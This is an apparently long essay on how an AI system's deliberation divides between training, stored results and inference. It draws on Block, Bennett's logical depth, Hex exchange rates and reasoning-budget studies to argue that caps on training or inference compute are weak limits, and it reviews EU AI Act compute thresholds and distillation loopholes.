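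Aaronson describes how earlier writers used this difference to argue against John Searle, who had imagined a program that passes the test without understanding anything. They agreed that a giant table would not understand its replies, but argued that a compact, efficient program would need something more, such as representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but doesn't endorse it. If it is right, two programs could give exactly the same replies, yet one could be conscious and the other not because of the resources they use.

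A language model is compact in this sense. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 trillion bits, or one bit for every 5 × 10⁴⁵⁷ possible inputs of 100 tokens. Even if only one input in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, the model could not store a separate reply to each one that did, so it has to work out at least part of its reply after the input arrives.

However, a program's compactness doesn't show how much work went into finding it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program for passing the test might exist but take an exponential amount of computation to find. In that case, a small, fast program could be the result of an enormous earlier search.

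Block had also considered making efficiency part of the definition of intelligence, a proposal the philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed. Block replies that this concedes the main point, because efficiency is a fact about how a system works inside. The condition is also hard to state, because a cleverly shortened table might qualify if a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, while people might not qualify if it has to avoid that growth altogether. Block also describes a machine that imitates a person by calculating the movement of every particle in their body. It could avoid exponential growth, but Block thinks it arguably isn't intelligent.

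### A table made by chance

A random process could fill the table with replies that all happen to be sensible. Yudkowsky objects that chance is an extremely poor explanation for such a table, and that only the philosopher imagining it picks it out from all the useless ones. He still thinks a table really drawn by pure chance would not be conscious. Block likewise says that a machine produced by "cosmic accident" would be as unintelligent as one that programmers had filled, because its processing would be equally simple.

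A table identical to this random one could also be recorded from a simulated person. The recorded table would have a vast amount of deliberation behind it, and the random one has none. Compactness can't distinguish between them, because they are the same size and a program reads them in the same way. A compact program produced by chance also has no deliberation behind it, but it may deliberate every time it runs. Origin is therefore a guide to whether deliberation took place before the question was asked, and compactness is a guide to whether it takes place afterwards.

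Even a short table of correct answers is unlikely to arise by chance. Twenty random yes-or-no answers are all correct about once in a million attempts, and a thousand about once in 10³⁰¹. A long list of correct answers to hard questions is therefore strong evidence that someone or something worked them out, even if no record of that work survives.

### Logical depth

In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett calls an object logically deep if it contains evidence of a long computation. His measure of depth is roughly the time that the shortest programs take to print the object, written as a string of bits. The measure uses the shortest programs because they are the most plausible explanations of the string. A longer program leaves more to coincidence.

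Bennett gives the exact definition of logical depth in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) describe the same idea as the minimum time needed to compute the string with a program that can't be compressed by more than a set number of bits.

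Suppose the shortest program that prints a certain million-bit string is 5,000 bits long and runs for 10¹⁵ steps. A program that contains the string could print it in about a million steps, but it would be about 995,000 bits longer. If no program is both short and fast, the string is 10¹⁵ steps deep with about 995,000 bits of significance. The chance that it arose quickly is then about the same as the chance of tossing 995,000 tails in a row.

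A million zeros are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. A million coin tosses are almost always shallow too, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that lists them all. A string is deep only if it has a short description that takes a long time to carry out.

Bennett proved that a fast process can't turn a shallow string into a deep one, except with small probability. Copying a deep string is easy, though, and hardly changes its depth.

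Depth depends only on the string, so it can differ from the work that went into making it. A table produced by chance is as deep as an identical table that took centuries to compute. Conversely, an old rock may be shallow if a computer can simulate its ageing quickly. Filling a table by a wasteful method uses more compute than filling it efficiently, but doesn't make the table any deeper.

The measure also has practical limits. It is reliable only for strings of at least a few thousand bits, so a single result such as "draw" has no useful depth, even if it took years to find. Depth can also be hidden. If someone tosses a coin for each bit of a deep table and flips the bit whenever the coin lands heads, the scrambled table and the record of the tosses will each almost certainly be shallow, but anyone who has both can quickly restore the original. No general method can calculate depth, because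 a string that looks random might be the output of a short program that runs for a very long time.

### Advice strings

Complexity theorists have also studied how much a stored string can help, wherever it came from. In *Turing Machines That Take Advice* (1982), Richard Karp and Richard Lipton considered programs that receive an extra string, called advice, along with each question. The advice may depend only on the question's length. The class P/poly contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. Neither the time nor the advice grows faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its cube.

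The definition doesn't restrict how the advice is found, so a program with advice can solve some problems that no program can solve unaided. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If we number all programs and write the question about program n as a row of n ones, there is only one question of each length. One bit of advice for each length is then enough, because the program can read out that bit as its answer.

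The right advice exists mathematically, but no program could produce it for every n. The program that reads the advice does almost no computation, as in Block's machine, but here there may be no earlier computation that explains the answers.

One can also make the advice much shorter by doing more work later. Recording whether each of 1,000 programs stops takes 1,000 bits, while recording only how many of them stop takes 10. With that number, one can run all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. But there is no general way to predict how long this will take.

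Bennett similarly compares two ways of storing the same information. He calls the full list of which programs stop "wise", meaning that it is deep and makes many other deep objects quick to compute. The number Chaitin's omega contains the same information in exponentially fewer bits, but it takes so long to use that it counts as shallow and random by Bennett's measure.

A program with short advice can't solve every problem. For questions of 100 bits, a full table of answers has about 10³⁰ entries, and each way of filling it with yes and no is a different problem. A given program with a million bits of advice can solve at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of these problems, a negligible share of the total.

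Karp and Lipton also studied NP-complete problems, such as solving Sudoku puzzles of any size, whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. They proved that if a stored string of polynomial length made these problems easy to solve, a hierarchy of apparently harder problems would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does, so even unlimited preparation probably can't replace search on every such problem unless the stored string is enormous.

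### A tablebase, a trained network and a copied answer

For chess endgames with up to seven pieces, nearly all the deliberation took place during the five months a program spent filling the tablebase. Looking up a position is much like what Block's machine does. The whole tablebase may be logically deep, though its depth probably doesn't greatly exceed the generating program's running time. As advice, the tablebase only saves time, since a program could work out any of these endgames from the rules. It is also long, because each extra piece multiplies the number of positions many times over.

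Some of the deliberation behind the chess network's moves took place before it was given a position, in Stockfish's searches and in the training that adjusted the network's weights using Stockfish's evaluations. But the network also solved puzzles that were not in its training data, so it must have done some of the work when it received them.

The network's weights work like an advice string, because they are fixed before any question arrives and are used for every position. They may also be deep, since nobody knows a quick way to produce them. However, neither idea tells us what share of the deliberation took place in training. Counting operations does give a share, but it counts useful and wasted operations alike.

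A student who copies the answer 809 from someone else's AIME paper has done none of the mathematics. The number is no evidence that anyone did, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a random guess is right once in a thousand times. Random guessing would get all 15 answers right once in 10⁴⁵ attempts, so a perfect answer sheet almost certainly means that someone solved the problems. It doesn't show whether that person finished before the exam or was sending answers during it, like the speaker on Block's radio.

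Copying stored answers takes far less work than the deliberation that produced them. At 200 megabytes a second, copying the 18.4-terabyte tablebase takes about a day. The new owner can then use the results of five months of computation.

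## What a limit on one stage restricts

A rule might limit the compute that goes into training a model and leave inference free. It might instead limit how long a model may reason about each answer and leave training free. The case against relying on either kind of rule has three premises:

1. Performance depends on deliberation at several stages.
2. Within a certain range, more deliberation at one stage makes up for less at another.
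3. Weights, tables and notes can carry results from one stage to another.

If all three hold, a cap on one stage limits performance only if the other stages are also limited, or if more work at those stages no longer helps.

### Both kinds of cap in numbers

In Hex, ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search, as Jones found. Suppose the same rate holds for a task that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training and 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. A developer under a training cap can then reach the same performance with more inference, provided that no plateau comes first:

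| Training cap (FLOP) | Increase in inference | FLOP per answer | Answers before total compute exceeds the uncapped system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 15 times | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 6.4 billion |
| 10²⁴ | 225 times | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 440 million |
| 10²³ | about 3,400 times | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 30 million |

The strictest of these caps would barely affect a research group with a thousand hard questions. Answering them would take 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, a tiny fraction of the training compute the group no longer needs. A service that gives a billion answers a day would reach 30 million in about 43 minutes, and after that it would use more compute in total than it would have without the cap. A training cap therefore restricts mass services most and people with a few valuable questions least, which is the opposite of what is needed if the aim is to prevent a small number of dangerous uses.

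A developer can offset a cap on inference by training more. If a rule cuts inference from 1.5 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, for example, the developer can make up for it by raising training from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A service that expects to give more than 6.4 billion answers would save compute this way even without the rule. The cap mainly hurts developers who can't afford the larger training run or who expect too few questions to justify it.

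These figures depend heavily on the exchange rate. At a rate of 10, two tenfold cuts in training require 100 times more inference, and at a rate of 100 they require 10,000 times more. The bottom row of the table goes beyond the range Jones measured.

### Where the trade breaks down

For some tasks, only one stage matters. Precomputation is useless against a password with a fresh salt, so a cap on the work done after the salt is known would be a real limit. For recalling facts, a cap on training would be the real limit, because a model can't work out by reasoning a fact it never learned.

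In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on seven benchmarks. They divided the gain in percentage points by how many times longer the output became, so a gain of five points for five times as many tokens counts as 1. The average was above 1 on AIME and on a programming test, where each step depends on earlier ones. It was low on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test that relies mainly on recall. Whether a task needs a chain of steps predicted the benefit of reasoning better than its difficulty did.

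More reasoning can make answers worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what one person believes that another person believes. On the hardest benchmark, one commercial model's accuracy fell from 84% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69% at the highest. Limiting the reasoning of open models improved their results on the same benchmark, so a cap on inference compute could raise performance there.

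A training cap restricts more when performance plateaus as inference compute grows. In Hex, each trained network's rating followed an S-shaped curve as search grew, so past some point, extra search added almost nothing. Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, because getting past a plateau takes substantial research. But research does move plateaus. Ord reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, that shows no plateau over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. At the rate from Hex, that increase would make up for more than a thousandfold cut in training compute. A cap that relies on a plateau may therefore stop working when someone finds a better way to use inference.

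Carrying results forward has limits too. Stored answers help only with questions that somebody foresaw, and they can go out of date. A model's weights hold more general skills, but the model doesn't always combine what it has stored. Researchers found that models were much worse at combining invented facts learned through extra training than facts learned in their original training.

Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion is about performance, not price. A rule that multiplies the compute for each answer by 225 makes answers slower and more expensive, which may keep some people from getting them but doesn't stop anyone willing to pay and wait.

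### Agents with a time limit on each step

Theories of ideal agents also separate the work done at each step from the work done beforehand. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) describes a version that one could run in principle, now known as AIXItl. The *t* is the number of operations that any candidate program may use on one step, and the *l* is the maximum program length in bits.

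Before it acts, AIXItl builds a list of programs. Each candidate program must rate its own actions by predicting their future reward. AIXItl checks whether each string of a chosen length is a proof that some program never overestimates this reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and have length at most *l*. Then, on each step, it runs every program on the list for at most *t* operations and takes the action with the highest rating.

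If the proofs are P bits long, preparing the list takes time proportional to

P² × 2ᴾ,

while each step takes time proportional to 2ˡ × t. With proofs of 100 bits, preparation takes about 10³⁴ operations, and every further bit roughly doubles that. None of this work counts towards the limit *t*. Longer proofs can bring better programs onto the list and so improve the agent's choices, although the limit on each step stays the same.

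AIXItl is an example of how a theory can divide up deliberation, but nobody could use it for a realistic task. Hutter lists its preparation time as one limitation. Another is that AIXItl leaves out programs whose ratings of themselves are never too high but which have no short proof of this.

The factor 2ˡ arises because AIXItl runs all its candidates again on every step. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a later account of the theory, explains that this may be unavoidable if AIXItl is to match every program that runs within the time limit. A designer who already knows which program suits the task can leave out the others, which makes each step about a billion times faster when programs can be up to 30 bits long.

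Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the program that the designer would want to find. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on average on the same machine and in the same environments. In symbols, the best program is

l\* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where V is the expected value of running program l on machine M in environments E, and argmax means the program that makes V as large as possible.

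Their example is a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory that plays tournament chess against grandmasters. The memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results. That program is bounded-optimal even though nobody knows what it is. V accounts for the program's thinking time, because a player who runs out of time loses, but not for the work of finding the program.

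Russell and Subramanian also consider agents that must act by a known deadline. Suppose one procedure takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. They prove that the best program for a 5-second deadline runs the second procedure. The deadline rules out the 7-second procedure, but a designer may still spend a year looking for a 5-second procedure that is just as good. Similarly, a limit on thinking time that applies only to the finished program doesn't restrict the work that goes into designing it.

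### Answers without visible reasoning

The strictest cap on reasoning makes a language model answer without a chain of thought. Any deliberation must then happen during training or inside the network as it processes the question.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) measured what models can do under this restriction by how long people need for the same problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical AIME participant three to four minutes. The times are Opus 4.5's own rough estimates. On the whole set of about 900 fairly easy competition problems, the model still scored 45% when it answered at once, compared with 91% when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens.

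Greenblatt then tested how many reasoning steps a model can take without writing any of them down, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
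| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model did little or no better than chance. Each step needs the result of the previous one, and a network has a fixed number of layers to do them in. Models were better at adding up several separate facts, which they can recall in parallel. Recall is also part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 got all the two-step and three-step questions right and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

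A newer model can do much more under a ban on visible reasoning than an older one can. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao suggested that language models would still struggle to combine facts without visible reasoning by 2026. To answer one test question, a model had to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The improvement may come from more training compute, better methods or both, but either way a fixed limit on inference became less restrictive.

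A ban on visible reasoning also leaves some inference compute uncounted. Greenblatt added meaningless text after each question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. The network processes every added token, so it does more computation before it answers. The added text raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. The table shows the higher figures. There is a small chance that Gemini was also doing hidden reasoning, because Google offers no way to switch its reasoning off and Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

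Models can also reason outside the stage that is limited. When Greg Burnham tested Opus 4.5 on FrontierMath, switching off its reasoning mode barely lowered its score. The model had a tool for running Python code, and it wrote its reasoning as long comments in the code.

### Smaller reasoning budgets

A less drastic cap allows reasoning but limits its length. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, tested models on four mathematics benchmarks with different limits on the number of tokens per answer:

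| Token limit | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 91.4% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| 16,000 | 90.4% | 77.3% | 55.9% |
| 8,000 | 73.8% | 60.2% | 38.5% |
| 4,000 | 58.6% | 42.8% | 21.0% |

A limit of 16,000 tokens barely reduced Gemini 3 Flash's scores because the model used fewer than 5,000 on average. Lower limits reduced scores most on hard problems. Cutting the limit from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens lowered Gemini's score from 93% to 20% on AIME, but only from 99% to 82% on the easier MATH problems.

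On other tests, models use far fewer tokens than their budget allows. In *ReasonLab* (2026), which covers multiple-choice questions, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens then added no more than 2.1 points for any of four model families. At a medium setting, the models used between 7% and 20% of their budgets on average, so halving the budget would probably have changed little.

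Ord's comparison of two Claude models suggests that a cap could remove much of a generation's progress. If Anthropic had kept Sonnet 3.7's answers as short as its predecessor's, the new model would have lost most of its gains on all three benchmarks.

These losses are largest when the limit is unexpected. In tests by Zeng and colleagues where answers averaged under 1,600 tokens, GPT-5.6 sol scored 80% on AIME at low effort and 43% at maximum effort. It probably scored lower at maximum effort because it more often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

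A developer who knows about the limit can train a model to work within it. Zeng and colleagues trained small models to keep the useful parts of their reasoning and drop the rest. Before this training, Qwen-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, averaged 6,252 tokens per answer and scored 61.9% under a limit of 8,192 tokens. Afterward, it averaged 1,476 tokens and scored 62.7%.

At the rate from Hex, offsetting such a cut in inference would take more than three times as much training. The extra training for Qwen-8B took 38 hours on eight graphics processors, or at most about 10²¹ FLOP. That is under 0.2% of the compute for training a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens. So little was enough because much of the original reasoning was unnecessary. Once a developer has removed the unnecessary reasoning, a stricter limit should be much harder to offset.

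### Capping every stage

The most direct remedy is to cap inference as well. For the task that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training and 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP of training would need 225 times more inference per answer. A cap of 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer allows only ten times more, so the developer cannot do the task until better algorithms make up the remaining factor of about 22.

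A limit on compute per answer has to define what counts as one answer. A user could ask the same question 200 times and keep the best reply, or save notes from one conversation and continue in the next. The limit therefore has to cover a whole task, and somebody has to work out which requests belong to that task by monitoring what customers do, perhaps across several companies. Nobody can do this for an open model that people run on their own computers. The limit must also cover computation done between questions, such as overnight preparation for later ones. It would restrict long harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones.

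### Counting the total

A single limit on combined compute would let developers choose their own mixture of training and inference. Adding up all the FLOP would not work well, because heavy use raises the total without making any answer better. For example, a small model that gives a trillion answers at 10¹⁴ FLOP each uses 10²⁶ FLOP on inference.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of logarithms instead:

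score = a × log T + b × log I.

*T* is training compute, and *I* can stand for inference compute per answer. With base-10 logarithms, the rate from Hex corresponds to *a* = 1.18 and *b* = 1. A system with 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer scores 45.7. A system with 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and 225 times as much inference compute per answer gets the same score, as it should if the two perform equally well.

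However, the right weights differ between tasks. At an exchange rate of 100, a would be 2, and the second system would score well below the first. The formula also does not account for plateaus. Increasing a model's inference 100,000-fold adds 5 to its score, as much as multiplying its training compute by about 17,000, even if most of the extra inference does not improve its results.

Someone also has to measure T and I. Companies may not disclose or even track their training compute, according to the same paper, and customers choose the inference compute long after training ends. Distillation can also transfer abilities from a large model to a small one, so the small model's total is misleading unless it includes a share of the large model's compute.

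Ord suggests a simpler version with two thresholds. Rules would cover any system with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and also systems above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, if they were later trained to use a lot of inference. At the rate from Hex, a model just below the lower threshold would need about 225 times more inference to match one just below the higher threshold. The weakness is that the lower threshold would apply to most serious new models, because training for long reasoning is no longer unusual. *Exstill* (2026) reports that the strongest open models now reason by default.

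### Restricting what carries over

A rule could target the stores themselves, for example by making operators delete notes and caches or by banning distillation. Each system would then have to repeat its work, which would take a lot of compute even for harmless uses. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because results that took a lot of compute to produce can take up little storage. A million worked answers of 500 tokens each fill about 2 gigabytes as plain text, and someone can copy them in minutes. A rule also can't ban everything that carries results forward, since a model's weights do that too.

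Unpredictable tasks make stored answers useless, so no one has to control what is stored. This works for passwords and exams because the person setting the task can choose something new. Greenblatt collected more obscure problems for the same reason. Opus 4.5 could solve 80% to 90% of the problems from several well-known older sets without any reasoning, and it did no worse on hard problems than on easy ones, which suggests it had memorized many of the answers.

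A system can't solve new problems by recalling memorized answers, but it can still apply general skills it learned in training. For example, the chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations solved thousands of puzzles it had never seen. Outside an exam, a system's users choose its tasks, so a regulator can't make the tasks unpredictable.

### Limiting measured capability

A regulator can also test what the finished system can do. If the system can carry out a dangerous task, the limit applies whether the ability came from training, stored notes or long reasoning. This is the only remedy here that doesn't need an exchange rate between compute used at different stages.

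A test measures performance only at the inference compute that the testers use. *Exstill* reports that the open model GLM-5.3 scored 31.4% on a coding benchmark from its developer, Z.ai, with about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5% with about 75,000. A user with more compute might get better results. Testers also need to try several settings, because the highest effort setting sometimes gives worse results.

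Thorough tests are expensive. Wani and colleagues cite a cost of more than $2,700 for running one reasoning model through standard benchmarks. With 225 times more inference, this would cost more than $600,000 at the same prices. Even then, a later method of using inference could take the model past the tested level, so the regulator would have to repeat the tests.

Testing also has to wait until a model's weights exist, and by then somebody could copy or steal them. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, so a training threshold can still help identify early which models to test, even where it fails to limit what they can do.

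## Legal limits on training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to single out the most powerful AI models. Ord gives the main American thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla describes a stricter set from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The team wants countries to agree to stop work on superintelligence until there is a safe way to continue.

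| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Basic duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission, safety tests and risk reduction |
| US executive order of 2023 (no longer in force) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, which also depend on the company's revenue |
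| MIRI team's proposal | 10²² | Declaration, approval and oversight |
| MIRI team's proposal | 10²³ in post-training | Ban |
| MIRI team's proposal | 10²⁴ | Ban |

All of these thresholds apply to training compute, so a customer who runs a finished model a hundred times longer on each question doesn't bring it closer to any of them.

### Scrutiny and bans

The European and American thresholds trigger scrutiny. A company can train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and still sell it in the EU, but it must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and hacking. The MIRI team's 10²² threshold would require developers to get permission, and the team's two higher thresholds would prohibit the training run.

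Setting a training compute threshold too low creates unnecessary paperwork for some harmless models if the threshold triggers scrutiny, and stops useful research if it triggers a ban. A developer who stays under the threshold by replacing training with inference avoids some duties under a scrutiny rule, but under a ban gains an ability that the ban was meant to prevent.

*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) puts the training compute of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the EU threshold, but three and a half times the ceiling in the MIRI team's proposed ban. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a fifth of the compute went into post-training. This would be roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or seven times the proposed limit on post-training.

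### The European presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the presumption. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

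A developer can contest the presumption with evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer can't rely on its safety measures, because the Commission holds that the model would still pose the risks those measures are meant to reduce. The standard rises as the best models improve.

The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk group if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It could therefore act against a model that makes up for limited training with a lot of inference, but only after learning what the model can do.

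Passing 10²⁵ FLOP no longer takes an exceptional budget. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for the computing. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. A developer with 3,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of it, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 100 days.

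Developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will pass the threshold, so the Commission may hear about a model before it exists. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

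The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new Act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities and gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Amendments meant to simplify the Act itself became applicable on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

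### What the Commission counts

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment, with some exceptions:

| Counted | Left out |
|---|---|
| All updates to the model's weights | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private training data, including examples the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly available |
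| Training any existing weights that go into the model | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Experiments that help only by teaching researchers something |

Data that a model generates for training is called synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts as training compute under the guidelines. Much of the inference used to make a reasoning model therefore counts, though the same computation would not count if a customer requested it.

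The total doesn't have to be exact. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%.

It also covers companies that modify someone else's model, which normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Suppose another company had turned DeepSeek's base model into R1. If a fifth of the total compute went into post-training, the modification would have used a quarter as much as the original training. The company would have stayed below the limit even though it turned an ordinary model into one that can make good use of long reasoning.

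The Commission introduced the one-third rule with future modifications in mind and expected few to meet it in 2025. The rule is only an indicator of the underlying criterion, which is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training a model to reason at length could cause such a change with less compute than the rule's threshold.

### When inference becomes training

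*Training Compute Thresholds* is an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. It presents its authors' views, not the Commission's. Erben and colleagues propose two questions for deciding whether a computation counts as training:

1. Does it directly update the weights of the final model?
2. Does it create material for training that depends on the current state of that model?

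If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts.

AlphaGo Zero's games against itself pass the second test, because each version of the network produced games suited to its own further training. Search used nearly all of the training compute, so a rule that counted only weight updates would have left that search compute out.

It is harder to decide what counts as training compute when several models help to train another. To improve Tülu 405B, an open language model, the research institute AllenAI collected answers from Tülu and a group of other models. Another model graded the answers, and AllenAI trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for writing and grading the answers, because other developers could reuse the graded answers. They would count the compute for calculating how likely Tülu was to give each answer, because those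 figures are useful only for training Tülu.

This distinction has an odd result in distillation. Erben and colleagues count the teacher's inference if the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible token. They don't count it if the student learns from a stored collection of the teacher's written solutions, because the collection is reusable, even though the teacher may have reasoned for just as long.

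The Commission took a stricter position on synthetic data, counting the compute used to generate it unless the data is public. It did so because the Act's introductory text names synthetic data generation as part of cumulative training compute, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

### The case against tracking synthetic data

Erben and colleagues built on measurement guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI developers, and give several practical reasons for leaving reusable synthetic data out of the training compute total.

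The same example can take very different amounts of compute to produce. A developer may keep the best of 10 generated answers or just one of 100, and the finished dataset doesn't show which.

Developers also use data from models they don't control. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, came from 17 models, and the companies behind many of them had not disclosed how much compute they used. A company that downloads or buys such data can't reconstruct the total, and may not know which parts a model wrote.

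If one dataset helps train five models, a regulator must also decide whether to count the same work five times or divide it among the models. Erben and colleagues also warn against treating companies that generate their own data differently from those that buy it.

These objections are strongest for data from outside the developer. A developer that generates data on its own chips can record how long they ran, and under the Commission's rule for discarded examples it doesn't have to calculate a separate figure for each one. Counting the same work for several models is also reasonable for estimating what each model can do, since each benefits from the whole dataset.

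The burden of tracking small amounts of compute may outweigh the benefit. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. They point out that even a large counting error matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But the capabilities a model gains from a dataset need not be proportional to the compute used to produce the dataset. They also note that post-training can greatly improve particular skills with little compute.

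### A distilled model below the threshold

Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher model with a trillion weights. The teacher makes 10 million attempts at hard problems and generates 50,000 tokens per attempt, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The company keeps the million best solutions. It then trains a student model with 100 billion weights on those solutions and 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text.

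| What the regulator counts | Student's training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the teacher's 10 million attempts | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the teacher's training | 1.07 × 10²⁶ |

Under the guidelines, the middle figure applies. It is below 10²⁵, so the student could acquire many of the teacher's skills without triggering the presumption. Publishing the solutions would lower the figure further, to the one in the first row, but competitors could then use the solutions too.

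Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would put this student over the limit, but it would do the same to many weak models. Even a tiny model trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would have a total above 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out what share of a teacher's training compute its student has inherited.

In the cycle of amplification and distillation, a model reasons at length and its successor learns to give the same answers directly. If the developer keeps training the same model, the compute from each round adds up, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of that model. If the developer instead trains a new student from scratch in every round, the count starts again, because the guidelines don't include the compute used to train earlier teachers. The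 developer has to pay for a new training run each time, but every run might stay below the threshold.

### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made an influential case for training compute thresholds in 2024. They proposed using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, with the next steps depending on tests of the models themselves. *Training Compute Thresholds* lists the main advantages. Developers know a model's training compute early, and outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets. It also rises with the cost of training, so the burden falls mostly on companies that can afford it.

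Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in the same year. In Erben and colleagues' summary of her argument, training compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to capability because smaller models often outperform larger ones. It also doesn't account for improvements from better data and methods. Hooker considers the chosen thresholds arbitrary and expects fixed ones to become outdated quickly.

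Erben and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that regulators can revise the thresholds and that the Commission can designate capable models that fall below them. They recommend reviews twice a year and would raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they think 10²⁵ covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They aim to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time.

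Their reply works for a filter because regulators have other ways to find the models that the filter misses. It doesn't help much with a ban based only on training compute. As methods improve, a ban set at a fixed level of training compute permits increasingly capable models, even if nobody uses more inference compute.

The two aims also require opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator should raise it as training runs grow if the aim is to find the leading models, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to keep every model below a fixed level of capability.

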